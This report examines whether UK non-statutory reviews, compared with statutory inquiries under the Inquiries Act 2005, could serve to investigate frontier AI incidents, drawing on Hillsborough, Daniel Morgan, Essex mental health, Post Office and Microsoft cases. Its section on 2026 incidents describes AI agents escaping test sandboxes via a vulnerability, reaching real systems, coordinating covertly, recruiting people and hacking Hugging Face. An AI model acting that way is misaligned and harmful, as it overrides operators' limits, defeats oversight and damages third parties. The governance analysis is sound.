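# UK non-statutory reviews as a model for investigating frontier AI incidents

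## What a non-statutory review is, and why AI incidents raise the question

A non-statutory review is an investigation commissioned by a British minister or public body and run independently by an outside person or panel. It has no legal power to make anyone give evidence, so people can refuse the investigators' requests for documents and interviews. The investigators then write a report, usually with recommendations. The main alternative is a statutory inquiry, a public inquiry under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, whose chair can require people to attend as witnesses or produce documents.

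The same choice now arises after serious incidents at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of these companies are private and have their headquarters outside Britain. They and their staff hold nearly all the evidence about their own incidents: system logs, internal messages, staff memories, and transcripts (records of an AI agent's actions during a run, often with its written reasoning). Britain has long experience of investigating failures without compulsion, the legal power to demand evidence, backed by a penalty or court order. Most of that experience comes from hospitals, police forces and government departments, and it is unclear how much of it would apply to an AI company.

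### The main forms

Officials often use "review", "panel", "investigation" and "inquiry" for much the same thing. *Statutory public inquiries*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Browning, 2024), lists four forms of non-statutory public inquiry: ad hoc inquiries (including independent panels), Committees of Privy Counsellors, Royal Commissions and departmental inquiries. *Public inquiries*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, puts "independent reviews" in a separate category from public inquiries. The boundary is not firm. For instance, a review of maternity care in Leeds was first announced, in October 2025, as a public inquiry. In this report, all of these count as non-statutory reviews because none of them can compel evidence.

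Three of the forms are plausible models for investigating an AI incident. In an ad hoc inquiry, a minister appoints a chair to look into one set of events, and the chair designs a procedure to suit those events. An independent panel is an ad hoc inquiry with several members, which helps when the subject needs more than one kind of expertise. A departmental review is closer to government, because the department commissions it, often on a narrower question, and may supply the staff.

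None of these forms needs an Act of Parliament to authorise it. The 2005 Act left in place the existing power of ministers and others to hold inquiries outside it (section 44(4)). Whoever commissions a review can therefore choose almost any scope and method that the participants will accept.

### How it differs from a statutory inquiry

| | Statutory inquiry | Non-statutory review |
|---|---|---|
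| Who appoints the chair | A minister, in writing (section 4) | A minister or another public body |
| Who writes the terms of reference | The minister, after consulting the chair (section 5) | The commissioner, with no statutory procedure |
| Evidence on oath | The chair may take it (section 17) | Not available |
| Hearings | Open to the public so far as the chair thinks reasonable, subject to restrictions (sections 18 and 19) | Public or private, as the commissioner and chair decide |
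| Documents and witnesses | The chair can require them (section 21) | The chair can ask for them |
| Publication of the report | In full, with listed exceptions (section 25) | No duty under the Act |

The terms of reference set out in writing what an investigation may and may not examine. Ministers have a strong influence over them in both statutory inquiries and non-statutory reviews. *Public inquiries*, a longer Institute for Government study (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), points out that ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry, what it covers, who chairs it and what powers it has. In a statutory inquiry, the minister must not appoint anyone with a direct interest in the matter, or a close association with an interested party, unless the connection could not reasonably be regarded as affecting impartiality (section 9). The minister must also inform Parliament or the relevant devolved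 assembly of any changes to the terms (section 6). The minister can suspend an inquiry, end it early or, on specified grounds, remove a panel member, although according to the Institute for Government no minister has ever removed a chair or shut down a whole inquiry. A non-statutory review has only those equivalent protections that its commissioner has agreed to.

Ministers still have reasons to prefer a non-statutory review, even though it is weaker. Browning quotes Lord Faulks, then a justice minister, who told the House of Lords in 2015 that the Act is always the starting point but that ministers consider alternatives with time and cost in mind. The Institute for Government found that statutory inquiries have taken twice as long on average as non-statutory ones. Part of that gap is probably because the largest and most contested matters tend to get statutory inquiries. McKee and colleagues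 report that the average cost per inquiry rose from £8.2 million between 2005 and 2014 to £69.4 million over the following ten years. For AI, the delay may matter more than the money, because companies replace their models every few months and a report published three years after an incident would describe systems no longer in use.

### What the Inquiries Act adds

The central power is in section 21 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*. The chair can require a person, by written notice, to attend and give evidence, provide a written statement, hand over documents in their custody or control, or produce "any other thing" for inspection, examination or testing. A document means information recorded in any form (section 43), which would cover an agent's transcript or an internal chat log. It is less clear whether an AI model counts as "any other thing" for testing. A recipient can object that compliance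 is impossible or unreasonable. The chair rules on the objection and, if it is that compliance is unreasonable, must consider the public interest in obtaining the information and its likely importance.

Privilege limits this power. Under section 22 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, nobody has to give an inquiry anything that a court could not make them give in civil proceedings. The most familiar example is legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. This could matter a good deal with AI companies, because a company that expects to be sued may have its lawyers run the internal investigation, and the chair may then be unable to obtain parts of that work. Public interest immunity, which covers material whose disclosure would harm the public interest, applies as it would in court. Commercial secrecy mostly matters later, when the minister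 or the chair decides whether to restrict publication of evidence under section 19. Damage from disclosing commercially sensitive information is one of the factors they weigh, so a chair can read documents that are never made public.

Section 35 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* makes it a crime to ignore a section 21 notice without reasonable excuse, to do something intended to distort evidence or keep it from the panel, or to deliberately conceal, alter or destroy a document that the panel would be likely to want. The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of £1,000. The Act sets the maximum prison term at 51 weeks in England and Wales and six months in Scotland and Northern Ireland, but section 44(3) reduces the 51 weeks to six months for offences committed before the commencement of a provision in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, only the chair can start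 a prosecution for ignoring a notice.

A £1,000 fine would not deter a company with revenues in the billions, though the prospect of prison might well persuade an individual executive to comply. Section 36 is the more serious threat to a company. It allows the chair to certify a refusal, or a threatened refusal, to the High Court (in Scotland, the Court of Session), which can then make any order it could have made in its own proceedings. A company that defies the order can be punished for contempt of court.

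Section 37 of the Act prevents anyone from suing a statutory inquiry's panel members, lawyers or staff over things done in the course of their duties. It also gives evidence to the inquiry and the inquiry's report the same protection from defamation claims as court proceedings. The Act does not protect the chair of a non-statutory review, who must rely on the general law or on an indemnity from the department. The risk of being sued seldom looks like the main worry when the subject is a hospital trust, but a review that intends to criticise a wealthy company by name would have to consider it.

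Despite these powers, a statutory inquiry cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability (section 2), and neither can a non-statutory review. A statutory inquiry can still find facts from which others are likely to infer liability, and under the Act that likelihood should not inhibit the panel. Both exist to establish what happened and, in most cases, how to stop it happening again.

Section 15 of the *Inquiries Act 2005* lets a minister convert a non-statutory review into a statutory inquiry part-way through. The events must be a matter of public concern, the minister must consult the chair, and whoever set up the original investigation must consent. The minister then gives notice, with terms of reference that may differ from the old ones, and the existing panel and staff carry on. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry and the Lampard Inquiry into mental health services in Essex were both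 converted, which Browning says was to help ensure that potential witnesses engaged. In the House of Lords, Carter (2025, *Public Inquiries*) noted that the Lords committee on statutory inquiries had recommended that ministers keep in mind the option of starting without statutory powers and converting if witnesses fail to cooperate.

Conversion has two limits that bear on AI incidents. First, it does not work backwards. Obligations under the Act begin only at the date of conversion (section 16), and the section 35 offences cover only conduct during the inquiry, which for a converted inquiry starts on the same date. A company that deleted logs while the review was still voluntary would have committed no offence under section 35, though it might have broken other laws. Second, conversion requires consent. If an AI company had commissioned an outside investigation of its own incident, a minister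 could not convert the investigation over the company's objection and would have to set up a fresh inquiry under section 1.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported incidents in which AI agents had acted outside the limits their operators intended. AISI is a government body, not a regulator, that tests frontier models by agreement with the developers, and its incident arose in its own tests. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described the common pattern in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a written statement to Parliament of 7 September (HCWS314). Operators gave an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no further instruction. Agents got round technical controls, in one case by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment,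 and reached real-world systems they were not meant to reach. In one incident hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through an unintended channel, and in some instances agents tried to get real people to act for them. Narayan also stressed that all the incidents arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that some environments were misconfigured or included tasks that were impossible as instructed.

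Narayan told Parliament that existing good security practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. This finding about their causes is important because it implies that the remedy is mostly to apply known methods properly. It may well be right, but the statement describes the incidents as reported by the three organisations themselves, and does not indicate that anyone from outside had examined the underlying records on the government's behalf. AISI investigated its own incident and published the results. Narayan promised money for an incident response capability and further work on cyber security guidance, but no independent review of what had happened at the companies.

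The UK also has no frontier AI statute that would place duties on the developers of the most capable models and give an official the job of investigating incidents. If a minister wanted an outside account of the next such incident, the most readily available options would be an inquiry under the 2005 Act or a non-statutory review, which could start within weeks but would depend on the company's goodwill.

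### The argument for using the British model

The case for the non-statutory review as a template rests on five premises.

1. *People who hold the evidence cooperate without compulsion.* There is some official support for this. In the government's explanatory notes to section 21 of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, experience from past inquiries is that "the vast majority" of informal requests succeed. The notes concern a chair who has a formal power in reserve, however. People may answer a polite letter more readily when they know that a notice can follow it.

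2. *Whatever makes them cooperate is also present at private AI firms.* Public bodies depend on ministers for money and appointments, and their officials may soon have a legal duty as well. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would create a duty of candour, a duty to volunteer relevant information without waiting for a request. MPs backed it in July 2026 and sent it to the Lords, according to Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026). Its accompanying duty to assist would extend to non-statutory inquiries that a minister sets up, but the Institute for Government notes that it would bind only government, public bodies and officials. An AI developer would be outside it. If such a company cooperates, the cause has to be something else, such as its reputation, its customers or the fear of harsher regulation.

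3. *The investigator stays independent although access depends on consent.* A company that can withdraw access can also attach conditions to it: which records, which staff, who sees the draft. An investigator may accept such conditions for perfectly good reasons and still end up with a narrower inquiry than the public supposes.

4. *Witnesses speak more freely in confidence.* Non-statutory inquiries have a name for being less adversarial, and they can hear people in private as a matter of course. A statutory chair can restrict publication too, so the premise needs to be that an informal promise of confidence draws out more than a formal restriction order would. It also has to survive the fact that no statute stands behind the informal promise.

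5. *Someone is bound to act on the findings.* When a health secretary commissions a review of an NHS trust, the person who receives the report has authority over the body it criticises. No British minister has that kind of authority over a company in San Francisco. The record at home is not strong either. The Thirlwall Inquiry looked back at 29 statutory and non-statutory inquiries since 1994 and, as McKee and colleagues report, found that 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations had been adopted, or roughly a fifth.

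How the argument fails depends on which premise is false. The premises about cooperation matter most, because without cooperation there is little to investigate. They are also the ones whose failure could be partly remedied by converting the review into a statutory inquiry, provided that a British notice can reach the evidence. If investigators lose their independence or witnesses hold back, readers will have less reason to believe the report. If nobody has to act on the findings, even an accurate report may change nothing.

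A question underlying all five is whether the material a company withholds would have changed the conclusions. Every investigation has gaps in its evidence, and not all of them are serious. In the incident where hundreds of agents coordinated over several days, an investigator with half the transcripts could probably establish that the agents were coordinating, and roughly how. But the evidence of whether an engineer noticed on the first day and let the run continue might be in a single internal message, and an investigator who had to rely on the company's selection of documents might never learn that the message existed.

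## When public bodies cooperate without being compelled

Public bodies have given huge quantities of evidence to British reviews that had no power to demand it, but they have also kept some of those reviews waiting for years. The panels on the Hillsborough disaster and the murder of Daniel Morgan had very different experiences despite having much the same legal position. In three other cases, investigators examined the same events first without the power to compel evidence and later with it. These cases are about the closest available to an experiment, but they don't isolate the effect of legal powers, because the later investigation usually had more time, money and political support as well.

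### The Hillsborough Independent Panel

A crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield on 15 April 1989 killed 97 people. A judge-led inquiry, inquests, a second judge's review of new evidence and a private prosecution of two senior police officers followed over the next 11 years, but many bereaved families still believed that the full story had not come out. In January 2010 the home secretary, Alan Johnson, appointed a nine-member panel under James Jones, the Bishop of Liverpool, to get the records published and explain what they added to public understanding. The Hillsborough Independent Panel (2012) worked mainly from documents, so reluctant witnesses were a much smaller problem than for most inquiries.

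The government had published a disclosure protocol alongside the Hillsborough Independent Panel's *Terms of Reference*. It worked as follows:

1. Each public agency would archive and catalogue its relevant records before passing them to the panel.
2. The panel would see everything first, then the families, then the public.
3. An agency could keep some material from the public, chiefly legally privileged documents, information that the law barred it from releasing, and papers showing the views of ministers.
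4. The panel would normally still see this material in confidence and publish a description of it. For the very few documents that even the panel could not see, the agency would supply the description.
5. If the panel and an agency disagreed, an existing advisory council on public records would give independent advice.

Under this arrangement, the agencies decided whether an exception applied, and the council could only advise. This hardly mattered in practice, because every public sector body the panel approached allowed unrestricted access. The government withheld nothing, not even Cabinet minutes, and the panel never had to refer a public body's redactions to the advisory council. In total, the panel reviewed more than 450,000 pages from 84 organisations and individuals.

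The panel asked contributors to waive legal professional privilege, which a statutory inquiry could not have required, and the public bodies agreed. Royal Sun Alliance, which had insured Sheffield Wednesday Football Club in 1989, refused, even when the panel asked to see the papers in confidence. It was the only private organisation to refuse, though the Liverpool Law Society also withheld some papers on legal advice that the privilege belonged to others. The insurer's refusal does not strengthen the case for compulsion, because a statutory chair could not have forced it to hand over privileged papers either.

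The work was difficult even though the organisations were willing to cooperate. Most agencies had not catalogued their records as the protocol required, so archivists working with the panel had to do it for them. The panel asked organisations to search again several times, and some of these second searches produced more material. The panel also needed an order under the Data Protection Act 1998 before it could see sensitive personal data about survivors and emergency workers. That order took effect on 25 July 2012, seven weeks before the report came out.

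The circumstances were also unusually favourable. More than twenty years had passed, and ministers had already decided to waive, in effect, the rule that kept official records closed for 30 years. The panel could read what police, coroners and lawyers had collected during the earlier proceedings. An investigator who arrived at an AI company a month after an incident would have no such archive, and the people responsible would probably still be in their jobs.

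Some matters still had to wait for investigators with legal powers. *About the Hillsborough investigations*, a history by the police complaints watchdog, the IOPC, records that the investigations after the panel's report were the first able to examine the actions of West Midlands Police. Later panels adopted the Hillsborough approach. The Gosport Independent Panel's *The Panel's work* describes the same commitment to maximum possible disclosure, with organisations proposing their own redactions within an agreed framework.

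### The Daniel Morgan Independent Panel

Daniel Morgan, a private investigator, was murdered in south London on 10 March 1987. O'Loan (2021) said in *Statement by the Panel* that the unsolved murder has "dogged" the Metropolitan Police ever since. In 2013 the home secretary, Theresa May, set up a panel to examine whether police officers had taken part in the murder and whether corruption had damaged the investigations that followed. The first chair resigned that September, and Baroness O'Loan, a former police ombudsman for Northern Ireland, took up the post a year later. The panel reported in June 2021, after eight years of work. It cost around £16 million, according to The Justice Gap, a magazine about the law.

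The worst dispute was over HOLMES, the computer system British police use to record and cross-reference evidence from major investigations. Senior officers refused the panel's staff access to the relevant accounts for seven years. In a passage quoted by The London Economic, the panel wrote that it had "never received any reasonable explanation" for the refusal, and that the refusal had caused major delays. Lincoln House Chambers' *Daniel Morgan Independent Panel Report Published*, a notice from the chambers of the panel's barrister, attributes the time taken to the police, apart from a last-minute delay when the home secretary insisted on reviewing the report before publication.

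The Metropolitan Police disagreed. A paper in the Greater London Authority's *Daniel Morgan Independent Panel report recommendations* claims that the force gave the "fullest level of co-operation" throughout. The force's formal response, *Operation Drayfurn* (2022), reports that it gave the panel access to about 1.2 million pages and 17,000 exhibits, some of them secret or legally privileged. That is well over twice as many pages as the Hillsborough panel reviewed from all its contributors combined.

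Both accounts can be true, because a police force can produce a vast amount of paper and still withhold the tool that makes it searchable. The panel's complaint was largely about access to that tool. The number of pages is a bad measure of cooperation. An AI company could cause the same problem by releasing millions of lines of agent transcripts without the internal software its engineers use to search them.

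The panel's only real sanction was criticism. Byline Times (2021) described an independent panel as having, in effect, the power to shame public bodies into disclosure. The Morgan panel used that power about as fully as it could. It held that an organisation that conceals its failings to protect its public image is being dishonest for its own benefit, and called this a form of institutional corruption. Police Professional's *MPS accused of 'institutional corruption' over Daniel Morgan murder* quotes the panel's view that the obstacles it faced were themselves evidence of the force's lack of candour. But the threat of criticism in a final report is a slow way to resolve a dispute over database access, and the criticism came only after the seven years had passed.

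It is harder to say what legal powers would have achieved. A statutory chair could have issued a notice for the HOLMES accounts and gone to the High Court if the police refused. That would surely have taken less than seven years. O'Loan complained, in remarks quoted by the law firm Bates Wells, that the panel could not compel witnesses to testify or the police to disclose documents on time. Yet the same force was also slow with a statutory inquiry. The inquiry into undercover policing began in July 2015 with full powers but did not hold its first public hearing until November 2020. McKee and colleagues attribute a significant part of that delay to tension with the Metropolitan Police over what it should disclose and how witnesses would give evidence.

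A notice would also have failed to produce some of the missing evidence, because nobody knew where it was. In January 2023, more than a year after the panel closed, the police found documents about its work that they had never given it. The IOPC's *Investigation into documents not disclosed to the Daniel Morgan Independent Panel* (2025) notes that the force had believed them lost.

### Deaths in mental health units in Essex

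The Essex inquiry is the most informative of the before-and-after cases because its first chair, the consultant psychiatrist Dr Geraldine Strathdee, published figures on who had agreed to help. The government announced it in early 2021 as a non-statutory inquiry into the deaths of mental health inpatients. The main organisation involved was the Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust, which had replaced two earlier trusts.

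Many families gave evidence, but very few staff agreed to. In January 2023, *Open letter* (Strathdee, 2023) reported that the inquiry had written to more than 14,000 current and former employees, of whom 11 had said they would attend an evidence session. This figure is somewhat misleading as a measure of staff willingness. Hodge Jones & Allen, a law firm that represents many of the families, told the later inquiry that the trust had no current email address for about 6,500 former employees and had not posted letters to them (HJA, 2024). An update for staff from the Essex Mental Health Independent Inquiry also shows that the trust had been sending out the invitations to evidence sessions on the inquiry's behalf, and employees might reasonably hesitate to give evidence about their employer when the employer sends the invitation. Many of the 14,000 had presumably never been involved in a death.

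A better measure is the response from staff the inquiry had linked to particular deaths. In January, one in four of those it had written to directly were willing to give evidence. Steve Barclay, the health secretary, asked Strathdee to try again, and in March she wrote to him with the results. More staff had come forward, but three-quarters of them were senior managers, and the same proportion did not work directly with patients. Fewer than 30% of the named staff involved in the deaths under investigation had agreed to attend. In the letter, which the Essex Mental Health Independent Inquiry (2023) later published, she asked for the inquiry to be made statutory.

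The trust's records were a second problem. When Strathdee announced the inquiry's work in March 2022, the trust had supplied information about 1,500 deaths. In December it revised the number to nearly 2,000. The first figure was wrong even though nobody had refused to answer a question.

On 28 June 2023, after families had threatened to take it to court over the inquiry's lack of powers, the government announced that it would convert the inquiry to statutory status. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government acts to improve patient safety in mental health care* cited the difficulty of engaging staff and securing evidence from the trust as reasons. Strathdee welcomed the decision in *Conversion of the Inquiry to statutory status* (2023) but handed over as chair to Baroness Lampard, and the inquiry became the Lampard Inquiry.

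### What conversion changed in Essex

In July 2026 the inquiry turned to evidence from people involved in providing inpatient care, the kind of witness Strathdee could not get in sufficient numbers. One, a former matron, gave evidence on ward culture, record keeping and the care of a patient who died in 2019, according to *Thomas Coke-Smyth Continues to Appear in The Lampard Inquiry* (2026), a notice from the questioner's chambers, QEB Hollis Whiteman. Some of these witnesses might have come forward even if the inquiry had no power to compel them.

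Lampard has used the formal power sparingly. The Lampard Inquiry's *Disclosure Update* (2026) records 583 requests for information by 22 January, of which only five were notices under section 21 of the Inquiries Act. By July she had issued 14 notices, against more than 500 ordinary requests to organisations alone. According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Note on the Chair's Decision regarding Section 21 of the Inquiries Act*, she expects everyone to cooperate voluntarily and will not compel patients or bereaved families unless there are exceptional circumstances. So most of the evidence still comes in response to ordinary requests, as it did under Strathdee, but Lampard can follow a request with a notice.

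Some organisations were willing to provide information but asked for a notice because their own rules or legal obligations prevented them from releasing it without a statutory demand. This use of compulsion is underrated, and it resembles the Hillsborough panel's need for a data protection order. A person or company bound by confidentiality may be willing to talk but need someone to make the disclosure lawful.

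Statutory powers have not solved the problem of slow and incomplete records. The Lampard Inquiry stated in January 2026 that it had found no evidence of deliberate non-cooperation, and that the difficulty was finding, processing and lawfully releasing material in time. Its *Chair's Response to Submissions Made on 8 December 2025* (2026) nevertheless records that, after delays, the Essex trust was issued with a notice for essential information. The BBC's *Inquiry 'extremely dissatisfied' with health trust* reports that at one hearing the trust served a new witness statement so late that the inquiry had to postpone the planned evidence. In July 2026 the inquiry's lawyers admitted in the *Opening Statement of Counsel to the Inquiry* (2026) that they still could not say with any certainty how many people had died, and might never have a completely accurate figure. HSJ (2026) reported that the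 trust's former chief executive told the inquiry the trust had underestimated the work involved through poor planning, not bad faith.

Much changed in 2023 besides the inquiry's legal powers. The statutory inquiry has a new chair, a large legal team and a remit covering 24 years. The trust had spent £13.5 million on it by November 2025 and expects to spend £30 million, according to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS trust 'to spend £30m' on mental health inquiry*. Better tracing of former staff, which needs no legal powers, must have helped too. The inquiry now works with the NHS pensions and payments body to find people it could not otherwise contact.

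The delay has been long. Strathdee had meant to publish in spring 2023. According to the law firm Farleys (2026), Lampard's final report is expected in mid-2028, five years after conversion.

### The Post Office and infected blood

The Post Office, a company owned by the government, used faulty figures from its Horizon accounting system to prosecute people who ran its local branches. Ministers first set up a non-statutory inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, so that it could work quickly. In 2021, after the Court of Appeal had quashed 39 convictions, they converted it into a statutory inquiry that could compel evidence. The voluntary stage lasted less than a year, so it never properly tested whether the Post Office would cooperate. The court's judgment had also transformed the politics of the case before the inquiry gained its new powers.

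Even with those powers, the inquiry did not always get documents on time. In July 2023, two years after conversion, the Post Office's general counsel had to explain to the inquiry why the company had not disclosed documents that were due a year earlier. The inquiry's lawyers had learned of them only because the company had released them to a member of the public under the Freedom of Information Act (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry transcript, 2023). Williams postponed witnesses and, according to the New Law Journal's *All future Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry requests to carry section 21*, announced that every future request to the Post Office would come with a formal notice threatening prosecution.

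Statutory powers let Williams question the company's senior lawyer in public about the failure and make the consequences of another failure more serious. But a freedom of information request, not those powers, revealed that the documents existed. Such requests can be made only to public authorities, not to private AI developers.

The first investigation into how NHS patients had contracted HIV and hepatitis C from contaminated blood and blood products was privately funded and had no ministerial backing. Lord Archer of Sandwell, a former solicitor general, led it and reported in 2009. The Department of Health supplied papers but declined to send witnesses to his public hearings. Sir Brian Langstaff, a retired judge, led the later statutory inquiry and took public evidence from former ministers and officials. He concluded in his 2024 report that the government had hidden much of the truth and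 that someone had deliberately destroyed some of the department's files.

Compulsion probably explains much of that difference, since the department had shown it would stay away if it could. Langstaff also had public money, several more years and a government committed to the inquiry. Archer's experience perhaps shows what happens when an inquiry has neither legal powers nor an official sponsor. An outside group investigating an AI company on its own initiative would be in a similar position.

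### Why public bodies cooperated

Ministers can tell their own departments what to do. The Hillsborough panel went well mainly because the government had committed itself to disclosure before the panel first met, so an official who handed over a file was following policy. Ministers have less power over a police force, which guards its operational independence, and less still over a nurse who has left the health service.

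The Manston inquiry relies on this kind of control. It concerns the conditions in which the Home Office held migrants at a centre in Kent in 2022. The government had planned a statutory inquiry but set up a non-statutory one instead, which began work in March 2025. That choice suggests that officials can sometimes investigate a public body properly without compulsion, but the department was also under legal pressure. The arrangements came out of the settlement of a court case, according to *Can the non-statutory Public Inquiry model be used more?* (2025), an article by the law firm DWF. They include funded lawyers for participants and the option of public hearings if human rights law requires them. To avoid a statutory inquiry, the Home Office gave up some of the freedom that a non-statutory one normally allows.

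Career interests can also encourage cooperation. A trust's senior managers depend on the NHS for their next job, so they have good reason to be seen helping an inquiry that the health secretary set up. That may be why so many of those who came forward in Essex were senior managers, although they also had less to fear from questions about what happened on a ward on a particular night. Strathdee reminded clinical staff that their professional codes required them to comply with the inquiry, but most of those she most needed to hear from still stayed away. Concern for their careers could have discouraged them, because a nurse who admitted a mistake might face a regulator.

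The last source of pressure is the prospect that a review may be converted into a statutory inquiry, which can compel evidence. Ministers sometimes announce this possibility at the start. When the home secretary set up the inquiry into the 2024 Southport murders without statutory powers, she said that they would be added later "as required". An organisation that expects to be compelled to give evidence later has little to gain by refusing a request now, and may look worse for having refused.

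The threat of conversion to a statutory inquiry has to be believable, and it seems to work better on organisations than on individuals. The Morgan panel ran for eight years without any home secretary converting it, and the police could reasonably have concluded that none would. In Essex, Strathdee warned publicly in January 2023 that the inquiry might need statutory powers. By late March, the proportion of key staff willing to attend had risen only from one in four to under 30%. Two and a half months is a short period, but the people closest to the deaths were evidently prepared to wait and see whether the inquiry would get those powers.

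Cooperation with these reviews was legally voluntary, but in practice people and organisations often had little choice. Ministers had told departments to cooperate, managers had careers to protect, and everyone could see that a statutory inquiry might follow. Where those pressures were weak, as they were for former ward staff in Essex and for the Hillsborough insurer, people and organisations were much more likely to refuse.

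## When private companies cooperate without being compelled

Several private companies have given evidence to investigations that could not compel them, even though companies do not answer to ministers as government departments do. Most of these companies needed something the state controlled, such as a product licence or a contract, and some had already lost the main argument elsewhere. Their cooperation was less useful when they faced lawsuits or when only they had the records.

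### Drug and device makers

In February 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, asked Baroness Cumberlege, a former health minister, to review how the health system had responded when patients reported harm from three products. One was Primodos, a hormonal pregnancy test that doctors stopped using in the 1970s. The others were sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm a baby in the womb, and pelvic mesh, an implant for incontinence and prolapse. The review could not compel anyone to give evidence, but manufacturers did, including Bayer, which had bought the maker of Primodos, and Sanofi, which sells valproate.

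The companies mostly used the opportunity to defend themselves. Bayer maintained that the science did not show that Primodos caused birth defects. Cumberlege's report, *First Do No Harm* (2020), concluded that Primodos should have come off the market in 1967, given the doubts about its safety and the availability of other tests, but did not try to settle whether it caused birth defects. This approach was shrewd because it let the review judge what a careful regulator should have done without having to win a scientific argument against a company with far more resources.

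A company that expects to be sued has good reason to send an investigator a prepared position and withhold its internal papers. Campaigners and journalists found some of the most revealing documents about Primodos in a Berlin archive. In the pelvic mesh litigation, courts in the United States and Australia made Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, disclose internal documents to the women suing it. British reviewers can read whatever such cases make public, but they have to wait for someone to sue.

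Nobody could tell Cumberlege how many women had received mesh implants or how many had suffered complications, because neither the NHS nor the manufacturers had kept a complete record. She recommended a national database of implants. A review of an AI incident could similarly struggle to establish how often such incidents had happened before, because developers have no general duty in Britain to count or report them.

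The state had strong leverage over these companies. A drug maker cannot sell a medicine in Britain without a licence, which the medicines regulator can restrict or withdraw, and its main customer is the NHS. Ministers showed how quickly they could use this leverage in July 2018, when Cumberlege called for a pause in mesh operations for stress incontinence. The government and NHS agreed at once, although her review was only five months old and had no formal powers.

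Bayer is German, Sanofi is French and Johnson & Johnson is American, so a foreign headquarters does not by itself prevent cooperation. But these companies had to deal with a British regulator every time they wanted to sell a new product, whereas a frontier AI developer can release a model to British users without asking for permission.

### A private hospital group and a phone company

Ian Paterson was a breast surgeon who performed unnecessary or incomplete operations on NHS and private patients in the West Midlands. He treated many of the private patients at two hospitals belonging to Spire, one of Britain's largest private hospital groups. A jury convicted him of wounding in 2017. The government then set up a non-statutory inquiry under Graham James, the Bishop of Norwich, and it reported in February 2020.

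Spire cooperated with the James inquiry, but by then it had less to protect. It had commissioned and published an outside investigation in 2014. In the civil courts it had resisted liability for Paterson, a surgeon who was not its employee, and tried to shift some of the blame to the NHS trust where he also worked. It settled in September 2017, shortly before the civil case was due to go to trial, and paid £27.2 million into a compensation fund of £37.2 million. Paterson's criminal trial had also established the central facts about him before the inquiry began.

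Even so, the company's records did not reliably show who had been affected. Almost nine years after Paterson stopped operating, James recommended that Spire and the NHS trust check that they had recalled all of his patients. As with the deaths in Essex, an organisation can cooperate in good faith without knowing how many people were affected.

Spire depended on the state. It could not run a hospital in England without registering with the care regulator, and the NHS paid for a substantial share of its patients. It was also a listed company that needed to repair its reputation among people who could choose another hospital. These pressures are hard to separate from the effect of the conviction and the settlement, but Spire would have gained very little by refusing to help the inquiry.

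Vodafone had a smaller part in the review of the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people in May 2017. Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, commissioned the review from Lord Kerslake, a former head of the civil service. Vodafone had a Home Office contract to provide an emergency telephone system that would let police forces share calls from people looking for relatives. The system failed on the night, and Kerslake's report (2018) found that the failure had seriously hampered the police and caused families great distress.

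Vodafone apologised. It could hardly have denied the failure, because the police had tried to use the system and families had been unable to get through. The contract gave the Home Office a reason to demand an explanation and a way to insist on repairs. When an AI company's customers or victims can see a failure, an investigator will similarly need less from the company to show that it happened, but usually only the supplier can explain the cause.

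### Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board

The closest precedent in technology is the US Cyber Safety Review Board. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, on President Biden's orders, to investigate major cyber incidents roughly as accident investigators examine plane crashes. Its members came from government and the security industry. It had no subpoena power, so companies could decline to answer.

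Its third report, published in April 2024, dealt with an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online. Hackers linked to China had read the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They did it by forging the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in:

1. The hackers obtained a secret key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts.
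2. They used the key to produce tokens of their own.
3. Because of a flaw in Microsoft's checks, its systems accepted those tokens for government and business accounts as well.

The board recorded that Microsoft had cooperated fully. Microsoft explained how the forged tokens worked. It also explained that such an old key was still valid because the company had stopped replacing these keys by hand after an outage in 2021 and had not automated the process. The board used this evidence to conclude that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. So a voluntary investigation can be very critical of a company that has helped it.

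But the board never found out how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that they had probably stolen a file in which a crashed system had saved a copy of the key. By November it had told the board that this account was inaccurate, since it had found no such file containing the key. It did not correct the public version until March 2024, when the board was finishing its work and had asked about it repeatedly.

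This is a mixed result for voluntary investigation. The board's questions exposed an error that Microsoft's customers would otherwise have gone on believing. But the correction took about four months, and the board could not demand the underlying files to check whether Microsoft had looked everywhere it should. A subpoena might not have produced the answer either, because Microsoft had not kept logs from the relevant period that could show the theft.

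The board also had evidence from outside the company. The State Department had discovered the intrusion itself, using detailed logs it paid extra for, and then alerted Microsoft. AI incidents can also leave outside evidence. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, describes in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), how OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An investigator could learn from Hugging Face's records what the agents did on its systems, but not what OpenAI's staff knew at the time.

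Microsoft had strong reasons to help. The US government was one of its most important customers and a victim of the intrusion, and members of Congress were already demanding answers. Two months after the report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security asked Congress to put the board on a statutory footing and give it a limited power to subpoena companies that would not provide the facts voluntarily. Congress did not pass the proposal. Some people in the industry objected that companies would become more guarded if a request could turn into a legal demand. The Lampard Inquiry in Essex is evidence against that objection, since most organisations there still answered ordinary requests.

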